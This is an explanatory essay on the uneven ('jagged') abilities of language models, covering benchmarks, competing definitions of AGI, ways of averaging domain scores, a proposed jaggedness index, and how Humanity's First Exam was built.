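# What the uneven abilities of language models show about the distance to general intelligence

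## What an uneven capability profile is and the two ways to read it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, perform at an expert level on some tasks but fail at others that most people find easy. This pattern is called an uneven or "jagged" capability profile. Researchers disagree about what it implies about how far these systems are from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability.

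Two publications from November 2026 show the two ends of the range of language models' abilities. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found while working with the company's model Claude (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The hypothesis concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, and mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than 160 years (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). That same week, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026)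 presented a set of elementary questions that leading models still sometimes get wrong. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from more than one company get it wrong. The eighteen models tested included some of Anthropic's, though Alpöge may well have used a different version.

### How models acquire abilities and how researchers measure them

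A language model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple arithmetic units whose connections carry adjustable numbers called weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 175 billion weights. *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review, describes the first stage of training, called pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and outputs a probability for each word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the missing word. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of web pages, books and transcripts. That text covers law, cooking, chemistry and nearly everything else people write about, so the network gains some competence in all of it.

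Pretraining alone does not produce a model that answers questions usefully, so developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, the answers are scored, and developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from human workers, who pick the best of several responses, or from an automatic check, such as a unit test for code or the known answer to a mathematics problem. Researchers call the automatic kind a verifiable reward. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, wrote that training with verifiable rewards became a major stage in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Models trained this way on many tasks begin, without being shown how, to break a problem into intermediate steps and to go back and forth between ways of solving it. Developers can find huge numbers of automatically checkable tasks in mathematics and programming,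 but hardly any that test tact or humour.

Researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to find out what a finished model can do. A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The AI Index, a yearly survey of the field from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), converts the best model's score into a percentage of that baseline. In the *AI Index Report 2026*, a value of 105% means that the model scored 5% higher than the human group. The percentage therefore depends on which people are in the group. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, distinguish a representative sample of all adults from a sample of experts, and a model's score can easily fall between the scores of these two groups.

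Some human baselines also come from very few people. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, has a human baseline of 83.7%, based on nine people. Its makers used to state on their website that this beat every model they had tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but they have since struck that line out. With only nine people tested, a gap of under two points was always weak evidence that humans do better.

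### History of the observation

The roboticist Hans Moravec made this observation about computers in 1988, long before today's language models. He pointed out that computers could do very well at tasks people consider intellectually demanding while struggling with seemingly basic ones. As Morris and colleagues summarise it, high-level reasoning took relatively little computation compared with low-level perception. Moravec argued that sight and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years and abstract reasoning only recently, so people find the older abilities effortless and underrate their difficulty. This became known as Moravec's paradox. It fits the coffee mug example fairly well, but is a weaker fit for failures within language itself. GPT-3, for example, handled complex language tasks after seeing a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

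The word "jagged" entered the discussion through *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, circulated as a working paper in September 2023 and published in *Organization Science* in March 2026. The researchers ran it with Boston Consulting Group, and 758 of the firm's consultants took part. Each consultant first did a comparable task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4 (the most capable model available in June 2023), or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to prompt it. Of the consultants, 385 worked through 18 tasks on devising and launching a new product. The other 373 took a business case that required them to reconcile spreadsheet figures with hints in interview notes, which the researchers had chosen to be outside GPT-4's abilities.

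On the product tasks, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the work and did it 25.1% faster. Graders rated its quality about 32% higher, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). But on the business case, 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, against 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the overview, an average loss of about 19 percentage points. GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and many consultants followed it to the wrong conclusion. Coherence ratings rose as accuracy fell, from 5.86 without AI to 6.90 with GPT-4 and 7.33 with the overview as well.

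The experiment measured people using a model rather than the model itself, and it used one case to represent everything beyond the frontier. The 19 points therefore don't show how often GPT-4 failed in general, still less how often its successors do. The finding about difficulty is more durable. Experienced professionals, working on material close to their daily work, could not tell from a task's apparent difficulty whether the model could handle it.

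Karpathy gave the pattern its other common name, "jagged intelligence", in a social media post of 25 July 2024. His example was the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, which leading models had got wrong two days earlier. *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, a mailing-list note on the history of the expression, suggests that the consulting experiment probably inspired the name. Karpathy wrote that, "by human standards", some things work extremely well and others fail catastrophically. He added that "it's not always obvious which is which" (quoted in Metz, 2026, *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*). He also contrasted the models with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving tend to develop together.

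By 2026, institutional reports and the laboratories' own papers were using this vocabulary. Stanford HAI applied "jagged intelligence" to the contrast between a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and unreliable reading of analog clocks. At Google DeepMind, Morris and colleagues proposed ways to quantify jaggedness, and Kelly and colleagues introduced their elementary questions as a test of the "jagged frontier".

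### Why the notion is centred on people

A capability profile is uneven only relative to some reference, which here is human performance. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* defines the frontier as AI's strengths and weaknesses "relative to human performance", and Morris and colleagues call the concept inherently anthropocentric. No single person is equally good at everything, so they compare models with groups of people. Groups are also better at some tasks than others: most adults recognise a familiar face at once but multiply four-digit numbers slowly. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses would count as even. If the model were the reference instead, people would have the uneven profile, because they handle coffee mugs easily but are very bad at producing millions of lines of formal proof.

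Unevenness is different from shortfall. A model that beat people at every task, narrowly at some and by a vast margin at others, would have an uneven profile but no gaps. If a model were instead far worse than people, by the same amount at every task, its profile would be even, but it would still be a long way from general intelligence. We therefore can't infer how far models are from general intelligence from their unevenness alone. We also need to know which tasks they do below the human level and why they fail at them.

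The comparison also depends on which tools are available. Morris and colleagues compare an unaided model with unaided people, but acknowledge that both normally use calculators, search engines and other tools, which could change the result substantially. An arithmetic error matters less if the system can run a calculator and does so when needed.

### The gaps reading

On the gaps reading, models already have general competence, or are close to it, and lack a limited number of separable abilities. The same system can draft a contract, debug software, translate a poem and help find a proof, although nobody built it specifically for any of these tasks. On this view, its failures resemble a specific impairment in a person, such as being unable to recognise faces, which is a real deficit but does not mean that the person lacks general intelligence.

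The way models fail at elementary questions gives this comparison some support. The five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested solved every family of related questions at least once, which looks more like inconsistent use of an ability than the lack of one. If the gaps reading is right, what separates models from general intelligence is a list of gaps that developers can close one by one.

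The gaps reading depends heavily on the missing abilities being "separable". Fine visual perception could plausibly be a separate gap. The ability to pick up an unfamiliar kind of task, or to retain next week what one learned today, is harder to treat as separate because so many other abilities depend on it. A supporter of the gaps reading who counts learning itself as one of the gaps has conceded much of the opposing case.

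### The different-competence reading

On the different-competence reading, models have a very large stock of trained skills but lack the general ability that lets people master new kinds of task. A person's skill at one thing is often a good guide to their skill at similar things, but The Yale Review's essay denies that this holds for AI. The essay quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". On this reading, a model's abilities are broad because its training was broader than any person could match in a lifetime. An elementary failure then matters more than its share of the test score suggests, because it shows where training was thin and the model had no general ability to fall back on. Developers can keep adding skills and raising scores without bringing the system any closer to general intelligence.

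New mathematics is the obvious difficulty here, since no stock of existing skills contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A defender can reply that the proof took months of expert-guided work with Claude, in a field where a computer can check each step. That reply is weaker against the 377 results that OpenAI released in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a digest of reactions, reports both the guided work and the OpenAI results.

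People do not always commit fully to one reading. Sutskever had argued in 2023 that a network which learns to predict the next word accurately is "learning a world model", which fits the gaps reading better.

### The view that distance is not one quantity

Both readings assume that there is a distance to estimate, which is open to doubt because the answer may depend on what is tested. Morris and colleagues describe several frameworks for deciding what to test. A cognitive framework covers abilities such as reasoning and memory, in ten to twenty broad categories from psychology. A framework of practical skills covers skills such as writing and coding, and its list can grow very long; the European Commission's catalogue of skills has about 14,000 entries. One can also test the tasks that people actually bring to deployed systems, a mixture that changes with time and place. The same model might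 be close to the human level on the cognitive abilities and far from it on the tasks people bring, or the reverse, and no further fact about the model would settle which list is right.

Some scholars go further and reject the comparison with an individual mind. They regard language models as a cultural and social technology, like writing, the printing press or the library, that gives people access to what others have accumulated. On this view, it makes little sense to ask how far a model is from general intelligence, just as it makes little sense to ask how far a library is from being a person. This is hard to reconcile with systems that produce new proofs, which libraries do not, but the milder doubt remains. Either reading may be correct relative to a given standard, but a verdict has no definite meaning unless it names one.

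### What each reading leads one to expect

Five kinds of evidence can distinguish the two readings. Novelty and transfer are the most direct, because a system with general ability should cope with unfamiliar problems and carry what it learns from one task to the next. Correlation among abilities is weaker evidence, because training a larger model on more of everything will raise many scores at once, whichever reading is correct. "Fair testing" in the table means clear instructions, repeated attempts and the same material a person would get. The table's entries are tendencies, and a real result can fall between them.

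| Observable question | Expected on the gaps reading | Expected on the different-competence reading |
|---|---|---|
| Do failures survive fair testing? | Many disappear; a short, stable list remains | Many persist, or return when the tester changes the wording or surface of the task |
| Do successes survive novelty? | Mostly; scores drop little on problems unlike those in training | Scores drop sharply as problems move away from the training data |
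| Do the gaps have separate causes or one common cause? | Separate causes, such as weak vision or missing long-term memory | One common cause: poor generalisation beyond training |
| Do abilities rise together? | Largely, with a few identifiable laggards | Only where training covers them; each ability follows its own data and rewards |
| Does fixing one gap help with others? | The gain spreads across the whole ability and to tasks that depend on it; unrelated gaps remain | The gain stays close to the trained tasks, and neighbouring tasks still fail |

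## Choosing a standard of general intelligence and measuring a model against it

Researchers have no agreed definition of AGI, and a model that meets one definition can fall well short of another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test one claim against five families of definitions. The claim was that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported it. Definitions based on levels of capability, psychological tests or the learning of new skills did not. Economic definitions left it undecided without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person chose and scored all the definitions, so a second rater might well have sorted some of them differently. But the claim and the systems were the same in every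 comparison, so the difference in verdicts came from the definitions.

The term "artificial general intelligence" has had more than one meaning from the start. As Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Mark Gubrud first used it in 1997 for systems usable in nearly any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2001. The book *Artificial General Intelligence* stressed a system's ability to learn to solve problems unknown to it when it was created. Researchers today still use standards based on both Gubrud's meaning, which is about usefulness, and the book's, which is largely about learning.

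### Four standards

One standard is the breadth of human cognitive abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and capable as a well-educated adult's. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of research into which test scores correlate. The theory has a general factor at the top, a set of broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. The paper uses ten broad domains, each of which contributes up to 10 percentage points to a total score, and 100% means AGI.

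A different standard is the capability floor, the level a model reaches on its weakest relevant abilities. The best-known version is in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Morris and other researchers at Google DeepMind. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises it, an "Emerging" system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper also classes each system as narrow or general. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a narrow Virtuoso system. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the general systems of about 2024 reached only the Emerging level. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, notes that a 2025 update of the DeepMind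 paper kept that rating.

Later summaries differ on how strict this floor is. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* describes the condition as reaching the percentile on "most tasks", while *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes it as a minimum threshold across tasks. A model that does very well on 95 out of 100 tasks and fails the other five would meet the first condition but not the second, so the choice largely determines whether a system with uneven abilities counts as general. In their later paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues treat general intelligence as a floor with peaks rising above it, which is closer to the stricter condition. *Defining AI Agents* also reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to classifying every system as either narrow or general. They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks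 are.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a third standard, how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his reasoning, benchmarks measure skill, and a developer with enough training data can raise a system's skill without giving it any general ability to reason. Suppose two programs play a new board game equally well, one after ten practice games and the other after ten million. A benchmark would give them the same score, but on Chollet's standard the first is far more intelligent. The standard is hard to apply to language models, because outsiders rarely know how much relevant practice a model's training contained. To address this, Chollet created ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles, each with its own rule, so practice on earlier puzzles should help little.

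The fourth standard is economic. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to the number of jobs, the hours worked or the money earned, or whether physical work counts. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone but doesn't define the term. Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic definitions because a technology can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent, as the iPhone has.

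An AI can also have great economic value well before it outperforms people at whole jobs. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) treats a job as a chain of tasks in which total output is the product of the success rates. Suppose a job has three tasks and a person succeeds at each of them 70% of the time. An AI succeeds 99% of the time at the first two but only 20% of the time at the third. Working alone, the person completes the whole job 34% of the time and the AI 20%. If the person takes over only the third task, the two together complete the job 69% of the time.

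The standards differ most in how they treat a system that does well almost everywhere and fails almost completely at one thing.

| Standard | What it measures | Effect of one near-total failure |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of abilities | Average score across ten cognitive domains | Costs at most 10 points out of 100 |
| Capability floor | Level on the weakest relevant abilities | Keeps the system at the bottom level, unless the rule covers only "most tasks" |
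| Skill acquisition | Efficiency in learning new tasks | Serious if the system cannot learn the task, minor if it only lacked practice |
| Economic work | Performance at valuable work | Depends on how much work requires the missing ability |

### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues applied their definition to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Their test is a list of narrow abilities, each with a description and example tasks, rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a model against it by hand using the best tests available. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Each domain in the table has a maximum of 10 points.

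| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Part of culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of induction; working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds; most images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
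| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Avoiding invented facts; some kinds of fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning; scanning a complex scene; half of perception |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm and musical judgement |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and simple arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

GPT-5 averages 97% on general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, and 40% on the other seven domains. The three strong domains all draw on material that is plentiful in written text. A third of the improvement over GPT-4 came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero because, as tested, it could not take in images or sound. Three domains did not improve: memory storage, memory retrieval and speed.

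Long-term memory storage is the ability to retain what one learns from recent experience. Example tasks include recalling the topic of yesterday's conversation with a particular person and formatting a balance sheet according to a standard discussed earlier in the week. Neither model showed any appreciable ability to do this. Hendrycks and colleagues call this deficit perhaps the most significant bottleneck, since a model that forgets everything has to relearn the context in each interaction.

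The test also caps the score in each domain. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics for handling arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus at the level of a strong student. A later model that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis could not score higher in mathematics. By this standard, the most impressive achievements of recent models bring them no closer to AGI, because they can gain points only in the domains where they are weak.

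No published score covers a model later than GPT-5. The website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Without running the test, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory when running inside software that lets it act as an agent, but doubted that it would reach 100% in every domain. The 57% score is for a 2025 model and does not measure the models available at the end of 2026.

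### How the method of averaging changes the result

The total of 57% is an arithmetic mean, so a high score in one domain makes up for a low score in another. Two other ways to combine the ten scores are the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of their product and penalises imbalance, and the minimum, which is the lowest score. As percentages, GPT-5's domain scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Because one of them is zero, both the geometric mean and the minimum are zero.

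The next table keeps the other nine scores as they are and changes only long-term memory storage.

| Score for memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 57 | 39 | 1 |
| 10% | 58 | 49 | 10 |
| 30% | 60 | 54 | 30 |

Raising the model's memory storage score from 0% to a still very poor 1% barely changes the arithmetic mean, but it raises the geometric mean from 0 to 39. That jump is hard to take seriously as a measure of progress, because a grader could move the model more than a third of the way to AGI by giving it a single point of partial credit. If the memory storage score were 30%, the two means would be only six points apart, so nearly all of the disagreement between them comes from one domain in which the model scored zero.

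*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) makes a more general version of this argument. It uses generalised means, which raise each score to a power p, average the results and take the p-th root. This gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p becomes very negative. The lower p is, the less a strong domain can make up for a weak one. Since no single value of p is obviously correct, Fourati averages the result over all values from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. Fourati's arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is 58% rather than 57%, which hardly affects the comparison.

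Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of the full score to keep the geometric mean from falling to 0, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. That result depends mostly on the replacement value, since one thousandth of the full score would give about 31 and one billionth about 8. The overall figure of 24% is less sensitive to this choice because it averages over many values of p, but it is still imprecise.

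Fourati supports the lower figure by pointing out that versions of GPT-5 solved about 10% and 18% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, much closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because the share of puzzles solved depends on how hard the designers made them, and there is no reason for it to match a score on a different scale. A better argument for the lower figure is that human abilities depend on each other. Limits on working memory, for example, can hold back reasoning and learning. If the same is true of models, a severe weakness in memory should also count against the abilities that rely on it, and an arithmetic mean leaves this out.

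The same problem occurs within domains. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning combines full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other people's mental states with half marks for induction and zero for adaptation. Fourati gets 19% for this domain using a weighted geometric mean.

Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept the objection. They warn that their total score could mislead. For example, a system could score 90% overall but have no long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. They also compare an AI to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, which doesn't fit well with a total that adds the parts together.

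Strict measures, however, can miss improvements. GPT-4 scored zero in four domains and GPT-5 in only one, yet both have a geometric mean and a minimum of zero, even though the improvement was obvious to anyone who used both models. Coey also points out that by the time an uneven system's weakest ability reaches the human level, its average and best abilities will be far beyond it. The minimum is therefore a lagging indicator, and relying on it is less cautious than it sounds. Coey suggests choosing a measure according to the use. The model's best performance matters most to a mathematician who can easily check proofs and needs only one success, while its worst matters most when a chatbot talks to vulnerable people and one failure can cause irreversible harm.

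All of these calculations start from the scores in each domain and leave out which questions the model got wrong. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) shows why that matters. Suppose a test has five levels of difficulty, and one system passes the three easiest while another passes the three hardest. Both average 60%, but hardly anyone would call them equivalent. The paper proposes plotting success against difficulty and measuring how widely the successes are spread, with a narrow spread counting as greater generality. This measure identifies a system whose successes are scattered across the levels, but it does not distinguish the two systems in the example, because their successes are equally tightly grouped at opposite ends of the difficulty range. To tell those two apart, one has to look at the curve itself.

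### Other objections to the breadth standard

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the domains equally is a choice. GPT-5 would score 68% if the three text-based domains made up half of the total instead of 30%, and 46% if they made up a tenth. The score also depends on which domains are included. Burnell and colleagues, who also divide cognition into ten faculties, leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Dropping speed from the Hendrycks test would raise GPT-5's score to 60%. But Burnell and colleagues also count attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking) as separate faculties. They say that existing tests of all four have large gaps, so nobody knows what GPT-5's total would be on their list.

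A deeper disagreement is over whether workarounds should count as abilities. A developer can make up for missing long-term memory by putting a huge amount of earlier text into the model's input, and for unreliable recall by connecting the model to a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality. Long inputs take a lot of computation and become impractical for tasks that build up days or weeks of context, and a search engine can't replace a memory of one's own experience. The objection is that workarounds are hard to distinguish from real abilities. Writing out intermediate steps, which GPT-5 was free to do during the test, could also be called a workaround for weak internal reasoning, and people use notebooks and diaries to make up for limits in their own memory.

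*Levels of AGI* takes the opposite approach, since one of its principles is to judge what a system can do and not how it does it. By that standard, a notebook that worked well enough would count as memory. Burnell and colleagues similarly recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and users never use the model on its own. They admit that if a tester wants to measure a system's memory for historical events and the system looks them up on the internet, the result measures its ability to search. Whether to include tools greatly affects the result here, because long-term memory storage is both GPT-5's lowest score and the ability that outside tools can most easily imitate. A system with a good external memory could score much higher when tools are included, without any change to the model's weights.

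Another objection is to using human tests on machines. Psychologists can infer something from a person's score on a short reasoning test about how that person will do on other tasks, because they have studied how scores go together in people. The same inference may not hold for a model, which may have seen thousands of similar items in training. Morris and colleagues say that researchers still need to show that success on cognitive tests carries over to practical tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues use broad task descriptions partly for this reason, and recommend rewording questions to catch memorised answers. These precautions help against memorisation but do less to show that the ten domains, which describe how people differ from each other, are the right way to divide up a language model's abilities.

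Todd suspects that a system could score 100% and still lack abilities that are hard to benchmark. His examples of what models did badly at the time are organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, running a vending machine while someone tries to cheat them, and learning from experience that no longer fits in their input. All of these involve several domains at once, over a long period.

### Which people represent the human level

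Burnell and colleagues say that earlier measures, including the Hendrycks test, lack robust comparisons with human performance. A score of 100% on that test means mastering every ability on its list, which is more than a college degree requires. An ordinary graduate would therefore probably score below 100%, but it is unclear how far below, so GPT-5's score of 57% is hard to interpret. GPT-5 would be 38 points behind typical graduates if they scored 95%, but only 18 points behind if they scored 75%.

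Burnell and colleagues propose giving an AI system and a large, demographically representative sample of adults the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tools. The adults would all have completed at least upper secondary education (high school in the US). For each faculty, researchers would then report the percentage of the sample that the system beats. A system above the median in all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. A system below the median in even one faculty would have a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real tasks. The profiles that Burnell and colleagues show are hypothetical.

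The DeepMind levels compare models with skilled adults instead, which is a much higher standard on specialised tasks. Most adults can't translate from Finnish, so any model that translates a few sentences correctly beats the average adult, but the median professional translator is much harder to beat. Todd defends this comparison by arguing that employers hire specialists for most jobs, not randomly chosen members of the public.

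The skilled adults in this standard are different people for each task. The translator who sets the standard for Finnish is probably not also a competent programmer, accountant and lawyer. No individual reaches the median of skilled adults on everything, so a demanding version of this standard would exclude every human. *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar complaint. A comment on the post suggests comparing the AI with the median person after appropriate training, at every task that can be done on a computer, and giving the AI the same training if it needs it. This seems fairer than either alternative. It also includes part of Chollet's standard, because the AI would have to be able to learn from training that works for people.

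### The jaggedness index

A total score measures a model's overall level but not how uneven its abilities are. Morris and colleagues propose a separate number for that, the jaggedness index. They put each task on a common human scale, measure how widely the model's results spread, and compare one generation of models with the next.

The common scale is the z-score. For each task, one takes the model's score x, subtracts the human average μ and divides by the human standard deviation σ, a measure of how much people's scores vary:

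z = (x − μ) / σ

A z-score of 1 means the model scored one human standard deviation above the average person in the comparison group, and −1 means one below. If human scores follow a normal distribution, a model with a z-score of 2 scored higher than about 98% of people.

Models outperform people by so much at some tasks that those scores would outweigh all the others. Morris and colleagues therefore clip the z-scores at a limit C, for which they suggest 3, so any value above 3 becomes 3 and any below −3 becomes −3. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, and they suggest tying it to a recognisable human level, such as the 99th percentile (a z-score of 2.3) or the 99.9th (3.1). An alternative is to base the scale on medians, which extreme values affect less.

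The index J is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores across all N tasks:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z − z̄)² ]

Here z̄ is the average of the clipped z-scores, and J is their standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared difference from z̄. Squaring the differences keeps strengths and weaknesses from cancelling out. J is 0 if the model is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below them on every task. It can be as high as C if half of the z-scores are at the upper limit and half at the lower. The change from one generation to the next is the new index minus the old one, so a negative change means that the profile has become more even.

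Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with 15 questions. ARC-AGI-1 is the first set of Chollet's puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to another.

| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
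| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's average z-score is 0.49. Its two results are each about 1.50 away from that average, so its index is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro has an average of 1.38 and an index of 0.91. The index fell while the average rose because scores improved much more on the puzzles, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was weak, than on mathematics, where it was already close to full marks.

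The example shows how the method works but provides little information about Gemini. With only two tasks, the index is always half the difference between the two z-scores, so it adds nothing to comparing them directly. A different pair of tasks could easily have shown the profile becoming less even. Morris and colleagues present the numbers as an illustration, do not endorse these two tests in particular, and leave measuring actual models to future research.

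The two human averages also come from different populations. People qualify for the AIME by doing well in an earlier competition, and Morris and colleagues treat them as experts, while the ARC-AGI-1 average comes from a much more ordinary group. Ordinary adults would have solved very few of the AIME questions, so with them as the mathematics baseline both models would probably have reached the limit of 3. The index would then have been about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. It would still fall from the first model to the second, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's index would be a third higher with no change in the model's abilities.

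The tests' maximum scores also affect the index. A model that answered every question on both tests correctly would have z-scores of 2.50 on the AIME and 1.57 on the puzzles, because a perfect score is further above the human average on the AIME. Its index would be 0.47. A much weaker model that scored exactly one standard deviation below the human average on each test, with 2.74 questions right on the AIME and 41.4% of the puzzles solved, would have an index of 0. It would count as perfectly even, and therefore as more even than the model that made no mistakes.

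## Checking whether a failure shows a missing ability

Scores such as GPT-5's 57% count a wrong answer as a sign of weak ability. But a model can also get a question wrong because the wording was ambiguous, because it ran out of room to write the answer, or because it made a mistake on something it usually gets right. People make such mistakes too, as when a driver misses a turning on a familiar road but still knows the way. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language from what the speaker actually says, which also depends on tiredness and distraction.

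A model has an ability if, under some reasonable set of conditions, it succeeds at most tasks of a given kind, including ones it has not seen before. If it succeeds under those conditions but fails when tested under others, it has the ability but did not use it in the test. The word "reasonable" makes this definition imprecise, but some limit on the conditions is necessary because a model could succeed at any task if the help it received included the answer.

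### Six checks on a failure

A tester can work through six checks, starting with the easiest, which is to ask the same question again. The software that runs a language model usually picks among the likely next words at random, so the same question can produce different answers, and one wrong answer may be bad luck. The later checks change the question or the conditions, and the last one involves people.

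| Check | What a change in the result suggests | Weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the attempt | The model slipped the first time | A model that guesses is also right sometimes |
| Vary the wording or details | The model misread one version | The new version may be easier |
| Allow more reasoning | The model answered too quickly | Long reasoning may be too slow or expensive in practice |
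| Change the input format, for example from a picture to a description | The model can solve the problem but did not take in the material | People manage with the original format |
| Allow ordinary tools | The model needed a calculator or notes, as people often do | The tool may do the very thing the test was about |
| Test people on the same items | If people fail too, the question is faulty or harder than it looks | The result depends on which people take the test |

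A failure that survives all six is good evidence of a missing ability. Few published tests run more than two or three of them.

### How Google DeepMind built Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, focuses on the first two checks. Kelly and colleagues began with popular social media posts that showed leading models making elementary mistakes. They expanded these into 500 trial prompts and sorted them by the skills they required. The 23 skills include counting objects, doing simple sums and following an instruction that forbids the most natural answer.

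In May and June 2026, the researchers wrote new questions, each meant to test only one skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five reference models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5) got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The question also had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a failure had to look absurd in a system that does so well elsewhere. This left 321 "seed" questions.

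The finished exam has 136 seeds, which cover 20 of the skills. Each seed has three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A seed and its variants form a family of four prompts, for 544 prompts in all. Of these, 316 include a picture and 228 are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Google DeepMind has published 112 of the prompts and keeps the other 432 private so that developers can't train on them.

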